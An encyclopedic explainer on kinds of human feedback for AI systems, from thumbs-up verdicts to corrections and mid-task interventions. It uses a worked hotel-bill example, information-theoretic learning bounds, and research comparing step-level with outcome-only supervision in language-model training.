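# Correction and critique feedback: marking, explaining and editing parts of an AI system's output instead of approving or rejecting the whole

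## Six kinds of human feedback, from approval to correction

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is what people tell a system or its developers about the quality of the system's output. Most of the feedback that companies collect on large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) is coarse. A user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, or a paid worker reads two answers and picks the better one. A *reviewer*, a person who checks an AI system's work, can also highlight a wrong passage, explain the error, rewrite the passage, or step in while the system is still working.

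Human feedback serves two purposes. In training, developers use it to change the model so that it does better on later requests from other people. In oversight, the reviewer uses it to correct or stop a particular piece of work, and the model itself may not change. The same feedback can do both. If a user types "the tax is 5%, not 10%" into a chat, the system can correct its answer immediately, and the developer may train on the conversation months later.

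Feedback that helps with oversight can be bad for training, though. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. That remark fixes the recipe, but a model that learned from it to make all pasta vegan would serve most people worse. The researchers had a language model judge whether feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% of the feedback should. A human annotator who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them.

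### How feedback changes a model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its *weights*, the numbers inside it, determine how probable each next token is. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the main ways to do this. Developers can fine-tune on examples of requests with good answers, and training makes each token of an answer more probable given the text before it. They can also fine-tune on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on such pairs, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

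Or they can first train a separate *reward model* on such pairs, which learns to score new answers. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training on examples works token by token, while preference training, as Lambert describes it, works on the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid. The preferred answer in a pair doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one.

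### A hotel bill with one wrong step

Three people stay four nights in a hotel, each in their own room, at 120 euros per room-night. They have already paid a 100-euro deposit and want to split the rest equally. An AI system works out each person's share:

1. Three people for four nights make 12 room-nights.
2. At 120 euros each, that is 1,440 euros.
3. Adding 10% tax gives 1,584 euros.
4. Subtracting the 100-euro deposit gives 1,484 euros.
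5. Dividing by three gives 494.67 euros each.

The tax rate in the contract is 5%. At that rate, step 3 gives 1,512 euros, step 4 gives 1,412 and step 5 gives 470.67, so the system's answer overcharges each person by 24 euros. Only step 3 contains a mistake. Steps 4 and 5 use the right operations, but their results are wrong because they start from a wrong number. A sequence of steps like this is called a *trajectory*. For an AI agent, the steps can also be actions, such as a web search or a payment.

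### The six kinds

A *verdict* accepts or rejects a whole output. Here it would be a thumbs down. A reviewer could give the same thumbs down for a mistake in any of the five steps, or because they disliked the layout but found no fault with the arithmetic.

A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two whole outputs is better. Suppose the system tries again and uses the right tax rate but forgets the deposit, arriving at 504 euros each. Both answers are now wrong in different ways. A reviewer who cares about the method might choose either, while one who cares about the final figure would choose the original, because 494.67 is closer to the correct 470.67. Reviewers can often also say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points. However, Lambert notes that early work with the eight-point scale reduced the ratings to a binary choice before training the reward model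 on them.

A *mark* points to the part of an output that is wrong (or good) without saying what should replace it. The reviewer highlights "10%", or all of step 3. A reviewer who highlights every wrong number will mark steps 3, 4 and 5, while one who looks for where the error began will mark only step 3, so whoever writes the instructions has to specify which approach to use.

A *critique* is feedback in words that describes what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. "The tax rate in step 3 doesn't match the contract" is a critique, and so is "use the 5% rate from the contract in step 3". For their experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues generated feedback on each error at three levels: a remark that the answer is wrong, one that names the problem, and one that explains the fix. The first is a verdict rather than a critique, even though it is in words. Critiques can also apply beyond the case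 at hand. "Always take tax rates from the contract" is a rule that also covers bills the system has not seen yet. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call such rules descriptive feedback and distinguish them from feedback that evaluates behaviour or instructs the system what to do.

A *correction*, or edit, is the reviewer's own replacement for part of an output. The reviewer strikes out step 3 and writes "5% tax, giving 1,512 euros". A correct edit can still leave the output wrong. Here, the final figure remains 494.67 until the reviewer or the system redoes the last two steps.

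An *intervention* is a correction, an instruction or a takeover that comes while the system is still working and changes what it does next. The reviewer sees step 3 appear and types "the tax is 5%", and the system carries on from 1,512 to the right share. The same sentence after step 5 would be a critique. An intervention is defined by its timing, and its content can be quite coarse. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, analyse the case of a person switching a robot off, from which the robot can infer only that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. For an agent that both calculates and pays bills, good timing may still be worth more than detail, since even a perfect correction after the payment does not bring the money back.

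Other authors divide the range differently. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback...*, for example, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues work with four input methods: yes/no, error selection, error correction and free text.

### Three senses of "fine-grained"

People call feedback fine-grained for largely unrelated reasons. It may show where the fault is, in what way the output fails, or what should replace the faulty part.

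Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness show which quality is lacking, but not where in the output the problem lies. If the hotel bill gets two out of five for accuracy, any step could be wrong. Highlighting "10%" marks the place without explaining the problem. The reviewer could mean that the rate is wrong, that the room price already included tax, or that "per cent" should be spelled out.

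*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses "fine-grained" for feedback that identifies both where an error is and what kind it is. Annotators highlighted faulty stretches of text in long answers to factual questions. They labelled each stretch either as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or as factually wrong or unverifiable. Missing information was a separate category that applied only to the answer as a whole, since missing text can't be highlighted. Annotators instead marked the sentences in the source passages that held the missing facts. They also rewrote each answer to remove the errors, so the dataset contains replacements as well, though "fine-grained" does not refer to them.

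Metz and colleagues distinguish the size of what the reviewer judges (a single action, a segment or a whole episode) from the number of options the reviewer can choose from. A slider from 0 to 100 gives a reviewer many ways to rate a whole hotel bill, but a rating of 40 doesn't show whether the tax is wrong.

| Kind of feedback | On the hotel bill | Where? | In what respect? | What instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
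| Verdict | Thumbs down | No | No | No |
| Comparison | "The other answer is better" | Only if the two differ in one place | Only by inference | Only as another whole output |
| Mark | Highlight on "10%" | Yes | No | No |
| Critique | "The tax rate in step 3 doesn't match the contract" | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Correction | "5% tax, giving 1,512 euros" | Yes | By inference | Yes |
| Intervention | "The tax is 5%", before step 4 | Roughly, from its timing | Depends on its form | Depends on its form |

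Comparing two versions can locate a fault about as well as marking it, if the versions differ only in the faulty part, such as the bill's tax rate and the figures that follow from it. Developers can build such pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked, had the model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and turned each rewrite into a preference pair.

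### Where the definitions strain

The annotators in that study also gave a reason for each highlight. They ticked boxes from a list of 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 to dislike one, and they could add their own comment. A highlight with only a ticked box, such as "inaccurate", is best thought of as a mark with a label. The label shows in what respect the passage is good or bad, but only in terms that the form's designers foresaw, and no ready-made box will cover the hotel contract. If the reviewer writes "the contract has 5%", the mark becomes a critique. Neither is a correction, because the model does the rewriting. CH-Wang and colleagues prefer this arrangement to direct editing by humans, which in their view often demands too much mental effort and is hard to scale up.

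A rewrite of the whole answer is harder to classify. Suppose the reviewer throws out the five steps and writes: "Each person owes 480 euros for four nights, 504 with tax, minus a third of the deposit, so 470.67." The result is right, and it is a correction in the sense that the reviewer wrote it in response to the system's answer. But no line of it matches a line of the original, so a program comparing the two versions would find differences everywhere and could not easily work out that the tax rate was the only fault. The rewrite still shows that the new version is better than the old one. Jeon and colleagues treat the analogous case in robotics, where a person supplies an improved version of the robot's whole path, as essentially a comparison between the two paths. That seems right for text too, though the rewrite can also serve as an example to fine-tune on. A rewrite works as a correction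 only to the extent that the reviewer kept the original.

"Try again, shorter" combines a verdict with a very small critique. "Try again" rejects the answer. "Shorter" specifies that the length should change and in which direction, but it doesn't mark a passage or supply a replacement. If the user never asked for a short answer, "shorter" may not report a fault at all and is closer to a new instruction, like the request for vegan pasta.

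Much of the feedback in ordinary conversations gives this little information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations between people and chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. Another 13 only pointed out that something was wrong, and 9 were praise. In the remaining 18, the user pointed out an error and also gave some information about it or how to fix it. (The paper calls these corrections, but a remark such as "No, I wanted..." is a critique unless the user supplies the replacement text.) *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies some follow-up messages as renewed attempts without feedback. In one example, a user asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, got a list, and sent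 the same request again with the word "Best" added. In another, a user who had asked for 20 more creative ideas for summer camp themes then asked for 20 more. The second user may have been happy with the ideas they already had.

### Corrections and demonstrations

A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes without starting from the system's output. Its text can be identical to that of a correction. An accountant who writes out the five steps with 5% tax without ever seeing the system's bill gives a demonstration, while one who reaches the same text by editing the system's version gives a correction. Metz and colleagues call demonstrations absolute and corrections relative, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) likewise treats corrective feedback as the relative version of demonstrative feedback.

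A demonstration alone gives developers only an example for the model to imitate, while a correction also includes the faulty version. Developers can use the two versions as a preference pair for training, and the difference between them shows where the fault was.

A correction can contain less information than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A demonstration that goes around the rug to the goal is evidence about both the goal and the rug, since the person could have shown any path, including ones that end somewhere else. A correction that pushes the robot's path off the rug is evidence only about the rug, because every path the person could have produced by pushing ends at the goal. Similarly, in the hotel bill example, a reviewer who fixes step 3 and leaves step 4 alone may have approved the treatment of the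 deposit or may never have looked at it, while an accountant who writes out the whole calculation has to take a position on every line.

### The claim for finer feedback

The argument for collecting this extra detail is that, for the same human effort, finer feedback teaches a model more and gives an overseer better control over the work. Wu and colleagues make the claim about teaching in their title, and report that marking errors and comparing answers each took their workers about six minutes per question. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two answers, and 455 seconds (9% more) to compare them and also mark passages and give reasons. These tasks involved fairly long answers that people had to read closely anyway, so the extra effort could be proportionally much larger elsewhere. A user who happens to know that the share should be about 470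 euros can give the hotel bill a thumbs down in a second, but tracing the error to the tax rate takes much longer. Lambert similarly writes that feedback on single tokens or in natural language offers a richer signal but requires more complicated data collection, and that developers have pursued it less.

Detailed feedback also adds less when the system could have found the problem without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. The small model Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with a reviewer's explanation, a gain of about 35 percentage points. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash went from 86.3% to 95.6%, a gain of about 9. With feedback from real conversations, the gains were much closer, at 27 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemini, so strong models may still benefit a lot when the request is messy and only the user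 knows what they meant.

There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that finer feedback reveals more about a person's goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about that goal than corrections do. A correction only sets the system's behaviour against an altered version from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two trajectories, including ones that start in different situations. The proof is weaker evidence about language models, where the two answers in a preference pair normally respond to the same request and so share a starting point. It also concerns what comparisons could reveal if a teacher could rank any trajectories, not what a reviewer conveys in six minutes.

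## How much each kind of feedback can tell a learner

### Counting bits

Information theory measures a message by how many possibilities it rules out. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can single out one of four equally likely possibilities, three can single out one of eight, and in general singling out one of N takes log₂(N) bits.

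Likely messages carry less information than unlikely ones. A message with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. Suppose nine in ten of the system's hotel bills are right. A thumbs up then carries 0.15 bits and a thumbs down carries 3.32. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is about 0.47 bits per verdict. This average is the *entropy* of the feedback. A verdict's entropy is at most one bit, which it reaches only if right and wrong outputs are equally common. A comparison between two outputs has the same maximum.

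A reviewer who names the first wrong step of the hotel bill, or answers "none", chooses among six messages, so this feedback carries at most log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits. It carries that much only if all six are equally likely, which would mean that five bills in six were wrong. If nine in ten are right and the errors fall evenly on the five steps, the average is 0.70 bits, not much more than the 0.47 bits from a verdict of right or wrong. The gain is small because naming the step adds 2.3 bits only for the one bill in ten that contains a mistake.

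A correction can carry far more information than approval or rejection, because the reviewer can write anything. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but that each token gives a trained model only about 3 bits of new information, because the model can already partly predict the text. The correction "5% tax, giving 1,512 euros" is roughly ten tokens, so it carries perhaps 30 bits. That figure is too high for a model that can do arithmetic, since the 1,512 follows from the 5%. If the model had considered twenty tax rates equally likely, the "5%" alone would carry log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits.

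Bits don't measure usefulness, however. The 0-to-100 slider can carry up to 6.7 bits, more than twice as many as naming the first wrong step, but it doesn't locate the error.

### From feedback to learning speed

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) connects the information in feedback to the speed of learning. In its setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as a complete solution to a problem, and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner starts with a set of *hypotheses*, each a description of the task detailed enough to determine the reward of every action. For the hotel bill, one hypothesis might be that the contract has 5% tax, and another that it has 10%.

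To use the feedback, the learner needs a *hypothesis verifier*, a procedure that checks a hypothesis against an action and the feedback on it. It returns 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, because a hypothesis that passes hasn't been contradicted so far but may still be false. If the reviewer writes "the tax in step 3 is too high", the verifier penalises the hypothesis of 10% tax and passes both 5% and 7%.

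Their measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. Take the actions that the learner has tried so far, and ask whether two hypotheses could both fit the feedback on all of them and still disagree about the reward of some new action. If so, the learner may have something to gain from trying the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which this is true of every action when its turn comes. When it is small, a few pieces of feedback settle which actions are good. (Formally, there is a tolerance ε. A new action counts if the feedback that one hypothesis would produce on the earlier actions gives the other a total penalty of at most ε² above the unavoidable minimum, while their rewards for the new action differ by more than ε.)

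The researchers then prove a guarantee for an algorithm called HELiX, which keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback, acts on the most optimistic one, and stops exploring once they all agree on a best action. The guarantee is an upper bound on *regret*, the total reward the learner loses over T attempts compared with taking the best action every time. The bound grows with the square root of the transfer eluder dimension and as T^(3/4), so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as T increases. Measured by this dimension, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from the rewards themselves, provided that the feedback separates any two hypotheses at least as well as their rewards would.

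### Five steps with ten options each

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hidden solution of L steps. Each step has n options (they write |S|), and only one is right. The learner proposes complete solutions and receives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The figures leave out constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | With n = 10 and L = 5 |
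|---|---|---|
| Verdict: whether all the steps are right | n^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | n × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| Demonstration of all the right steps | 1 | 1 |

A problem with five steps and ten options for each step has 100,000 possible solutions. Suppose only one is correct. When the reviewer rejects an attempt, the learner can rule out only that solution. An attempt with four right steps is rejected just like one with none, so the learner can't do better than try solutions one at a time, which takes about 50,000 attempts on average. Seventeen yes-or-no answers would be enough if each halved the remaining possibilities, but a verdict on one complete solution can't do that. The first attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of being correct, so the verdict on it carries about 0.0002 bits of information.

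If the reviewer instead reports that the first wrong step is step 3, the learner knows that steps 1 and 2 are right and that its choice for step 3 is wrong, which leaves 9 × 10 × 10 = 900 candidates. An error in step 1 leaves 90,000, but still rules out all 10,000 solutions that begin the same way. The learner can settle the steps in order, with at most nine wrong guesses at each, so it fails at most 45 times. The maximum number of failures now grows with the sum of the options at each step, rather than with their product as it does under verdicts.

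If the reviewer also supplies the right step 3, that step has one option left instead of nine, and 100 candidates remain. After each failure, the learner knows the right option for at least one more step, so it fails at most five times, however many options each step has. A demonstration immediately leaves only one candidate.

The hotel bill matches this description if each step is a choice of operation, such as "add 5% tax", rather than a number. A correction of step 3 leaves 100 candidates because it gives no information about steps 4 and 5. The system already has the right operations for those steps, so its next attempt succeeds if it keeps them.

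A reviewer who marks every wrong step, not just the first, rules out even more candidate solutions. The learner can then change all the wrong steps at once, so with ten options per step it fails at most nine times, however long the solution is. With two options per step, the learner knows the whole solution after one round of marks. Xu and colleagues also work out this case.

Readers can easily infer too much from the table. The regret bound grows with the square root of the dimension, so reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 50 lowers the bound about 45-fold, not 2,000-fold, other things being equal. A large dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues point out that some problems with an infinite dimension are trivial because the feedback reveals the best action. Their experiments don't compare kinds of feedback. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX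 earned more reward than a language model that considered one hypothesis at a time, but both received the same feedback, and HELiX used about four times as many tokens. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as unclear when feedback in words makes learning more efficient.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for finer feedback needs more than the counting. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

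1. The learner doesn't know which of many candidates is right.
2. Finer feedback on an output rules out more candidates than a verdict on the same output.
3. The candidates it rules out differ from the others in something that matters, such as whether the guests pay the right amount.
4. The learner interprets the feedback correctly and doesn't rule out the truth.
5. The number of outputs that people can review limits how fast the learner improves.

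If all of this holds, the learner needs fewer reviewed outputs to find a good solution, but the reviewing may not take less time overall.

Premise 2 follows almost from logic alone if the finer feedback includes the verdict. Someone who knows the first wrong step, or that there is none, also knows whether the bill is right. But a demonstration doesn't include a verdict on the learner's own attempt, which matters when a request has several good answers.

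### Misread, biased and unforeseen feedback

Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback is unbiased, and that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Each of these assumptions can fail for the hotel bill.

A reviewer who writes "the rate is wrong" may mean the tax rate, but the system may interpret this as the room rate of 120 euros per room-night. If the system then permanently rules out 120 euros, which was correct, every remaining candidate is wrong. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) addresses this problem with TRACE, a method that treats each requirement inferred from the feedback as tentative. TRACE generates several outputs that satisfy the requirement and adopts it only if the feedback on those outputs never contradicts it.

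The tests use up attempts, but informative feedback can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the user has K requirements out of H possible ones. Without feedback that names requirements, TRACE needs a number of tests roughly proportional to H. If informative feedback lets it extract a missing requirement with probability p or more, this falls to about K/p. With 1,000 possible requirements, three real ones and a probability of one half, TRACE would need about 6 tests instead of roughly 1,000. The proof assumes that TRACE may miss a requirement but never extracts a false one. In a film-recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, TRACE ended with a suitable film in 73% of cases. The best prompting method that Li and colleagues tried did so in 42% of cases with the same feedback.

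Feedback is "unbiased" here if, for every action, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better on average than the true one. Random slips by the reviewer therefore average out over many attempts, but systematic errors don't. For example, a reviewer who only notices a problem at the subtotal will always blame step 4. The learner then concludes that step 3 is right and rules out every candidate with 5% tax. A thumbs down would have carried less information, but it would have been true, and the right solution would still be on the list. Xu and colleagues find that if the feedback favours a false hypothesis over the true one by a small margin Δ, the regret bound gains a term proportional to the number of attempts, with a factor of order √Δ, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss falls to zero.

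Misleading feedback does less damage if the learner treats it as a hint alongside other evidence. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on matching users with a suitable language model, derives a regret bound that falls by one unit for each unit of informative language and rises by at most one for each unit of misleading language.

Xu and colleagues checked part of this by hand in ten games of Battleship. At about 96% of steps, the true hypothesis was still among HELiX's candidates. This is encouraging, but the feedback in Battleship comes from a program with access to the ships' locations, so the result isn't much evidence about human reviewers, who may blame the wrong step.

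The truth can also be something the learner never considered, such as a contract that exempts one of the three guests from tax. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies such cases for questions with several acceptable answers. In one setting, the learner gives an answer and then sees an acceptable one, but doesn't find out whether its own was acceptable too. If none of its hypotheses describes the acceptable answers exactly, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with just three hypotheses. Adding a one-bit verdict on the learner's own answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

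The 1 for demonstrations in the table holds only when there is a single right solution. Most requests to a chatbot have many, and for those a thumbs up or down gives information that a demonstration doesn't. But verdicts alone are such weak feedback that Pour and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

### Objections

The most obvious problem with the figure of 100,000 is that a language model doesn't search blindly, because pretraining has already taught it which steps are plausible. If it picks the right option at each of five steps with probability 0.8, it gets the whole solution right about a third of the time. It therefore needs about three attempts rather than 50,000, and each verdict provides about 0.9 bits of information rather than 0.0002.

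*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from one binary verdict per attempt. It works when the verdicts follow a model with unknown parameters, so that a verdict on one attempt is also evidence about others. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie have proved that judging only results need not make learning much harder than judging steps, provided the data cover enough of the possible behaviour.

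This objection is largely right, and the exponential gap shouldn't be assumed to apply to trained models. But pretraining helps less as tasks get longer. A model with a 0.8 chance of getting each step right will get fifty steps in a row right about once in 70,000 attempts. Pretraining also doesn't help with facts that only the reviewer has, like the tax rate in a contract that the system hasn't seen. Training on verdicts can also stall. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way still failed 29% of its training questions on all four tries. With step-by-step critiques written by another model, it solved 55% of these, compared with 7% when it was told only that the answer was incorrect.

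Another objection is that verdicts take little effort to collect when a program can supply them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the information from such training at no more than one bit per attempt. A run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provided up to 320,000 bits, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from 5.3 million attempts, received up to 5.3 million. Reviewers who named the first wrong step of five would have to go through at least two million solutions to match that. Where a program can check the answers, there seems to be little reason to pay people to mark steps just to get more bits.

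But a program can only check what someone has given it the means to check. It can compare a maths answer with a key, but not a hotel bill with a contract whose terms nobody has entered. Automatic verdicts also provide less information for the computation used as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay estimates less than one bit per 10,000 generated tokens for long chains of reasoning, and less than one per million for tasks that take people about an hour and a half. In oversight, more verdicts wouldn't help anyway, because verdicts on other bills won't correct the three guests' bill.

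The extra bits may also concern things that don't matter. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that information is a means to reward, not an end. An accountant's complete version of the bill contains many bits about wording and layout, and training a model to reproduce it doesn't single out the tax rate as the only important part.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained a model with 7.6 billion parameters on school maths problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with automatic verdicts, but only to 83% with demonstrations. Whatever the model learned from some 90,000 verdicts fitted into those 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. They attribute the difference to how easily the model can separate signal from noise. Over many attempts, the features that lead to success correlate with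 the reward, while everything else averages out. A demonstration has no label to show which features matter, so the model has to absorb all of it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues that verdicts provide few bits but precisely targeted ones, and that this works only because a strong pretrained model is already close to the solution.

The experiment is a good reason not to rank kinds of feedback by how many bits they provide. It is weaker evidence against demonstrations in ordinary training, where developers can adjust far more than 13 numbers, and it didn't test corrections. With a correction, the system can compare the faulty version with the fixed one, which makes the relevant part much easier to find. Xu and colleagues' measure excludes irrelevant detail by design, since it counts only disagreements between hypotheses about reward.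 Real corrections, however, often include irrelevant changes. A reviewer who fixes the tax rate may also reword step 2 out of habit, and the system has to work out which change mattered.

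## Judging each step or only the result

### Which step to blame

After a thumbs down on the hotel bill, the system has to work out which of its five steps led to the overcharge. Tracing a success or failure back to the steps that caused it is called *credit assignment*. Common training methods don't attempt it within a single answer. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has the system answer the same request several times and compares the results. It then makes every token of the better answers more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely. If the bill is among the worse ones, the 10% tax becomes less likely, but so does the correct figure of 12 room-nights.

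Verdicts on the result alone reveal which step was wrong only over many attempts. Suppose the system uses 5% tax in half of its attempts and 10% in the other half, and gets everything else right 80% of the time. Attempts with 5% then succeed 80% of the time and attempts with 10% never do, so a few dozen verdicts are enough to show that the tax rate matters. The 12 room-nights appear in both successful and failed attempts, so the updates that make them more likely and those that make them less likely roughly cancel. But if the system gets everything else right only 2% of the time, just one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and it takes hundreds of verdicts to show that the tax rate matters.

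*Outcome supervision* trains a system on judgments of the final result only, so good steps are separated from bad ones slowly. *Process supervision* trains it on judgments of the individual steps, so a reviewer can show directly where an error is, for example by marking step 3 as wrong.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A verdict can also be right about the result but misleading about the steps. Suppose the system again adds 10% tax in step 3, giving 1,584 euros. In step 4 it subtracts the 100-euro deposit and also a "5% discount" of 72 euros that the hotel never offered. That leaves 1,412 euros, or 470.67 each, which is the correct share. The errors cancel because the excess tax is also 5% of the room price. A reviewer who checks only the final figure will approve the bill, and training on that approval makes both errors more likely. At a hotel that does charge 10%, the invented discount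 would then leave each guest paying 24 euros too little. More verdicts help only if some are for bills where the errors don't cancel.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example, chosen for being unusually bad. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the right answer of 12.

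### Three ways for a step to be wrong

Labelers must decide what makes a step wrong, and the original hotel bill allows several answers. Step 3 is wrong in itself because it contradicts the contract. Step 4 does correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it is valid only if one accepts the earlier error.

A step can also be wrong because it lowers the chance of a correct final answer. Invalid steps often do this, but not always. The 10% in step 3 does no harm if the system rereads the contract before it finishes and reliably corrects the rate. Valid steps can lower the chance too. A system that works out the tax separately for each of the 12 room-nights writes nothing false, but it has many more chances to make a mistake.

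Labelling rules mix these meanings. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that makes the correct solution unreachable "without undoing that step". The same label therefore covers false steps and steps that block the correct solution. Uesato and colleagues also counted all later steps as incorrect, which on the hotel bill would include steps 3, 4 and 5. Under the rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step can correct an earlier mistake or be a reasonable attempt that leads in the wrong direction, while a step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues label only the position of the first error, because what "correct" means for later steps can be ambiguous.

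Developers can also produce step labels without human annotators. A program has the model continue many times from a given step and counts how many continuations reach the known right answer, which measures the chance of success from that step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step from which the model can still reach the right answer isn't necessarily correct. For example, if the system always rereads the contract and so reaches the right answer, this method would give the mistaken 10% tax step a perfect score.

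### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They fine-tuned one version of the model on complete solutions written by people, which provided hundreds of tokens of guidance per question. This counts as process supervision because people supplied every step, although they wrote demonstrations rather than marking the model's work. For another version, the team used only the final answers, which were one to four tokens per question. They had this version generate 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer.

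The study measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, which is the share of solutions that contain a wrong step even though the answer is right.

| Training | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus a judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
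| Human-written solutions, plus a judge trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions gave the right answer about equally often, but the one trained only on final answers was much more likely to reach it through faulty reasoning. The rates of reasoning errors are rough estimates. The 19.8% is an average over raters, with both raters finding an error in 7.9% of the solutions and at least one finding an error in 31.7%.

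The judges in the last two rows are reward models that score the 96 solutions to each problem and help choose one. For the judge trained on step labels, annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's attempt. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or a problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

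The judge trained only on final answers did almost as well. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. When they used such a judge for reinforcement learning on a model that had seen only five worked solutions, the reasoning error fell to 5.5%. They warn against expecting the same outside maths, because in maths wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

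In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with a stronger model, harder competition problems from the MATH collection, and about 80 times as many step labels. Workers labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing some 800,000 labels on about 75,000 solutions. Judge models then chose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The judge trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

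The two judges learned from different sets of solutions, so they can't be compared directly. Lightman and colleagues therefore also trained smaller judges on identical solutions, using the large step judge in place of human labellers, and step labels still did better. Uesato and colleagues had found almost no advantage in final answers. Lightman and colleagues may have found a clear one because their problems were harder or because they used more labels.

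Lightman and colleagues also showed that it matters which solutions people label. Labelling an obviously wrong solution does little to improve a judge, because the judge would have rejected it anyway. They chose mostly solutions that an existing judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. Finding these solutions requires an answer key, so the method can't be used for hotel bills whose correct total nobody knows.

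*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to tasks that require several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. Judges trained on step labels picked the best attempt more accurately than judges trained on outcomes, by 19% for an untuned model's attempts and 11% for a fine-tuned one's. A language model produced the training labels, although people wrote the test labels, so the study supports judging steps more than it supports paying people to do it.

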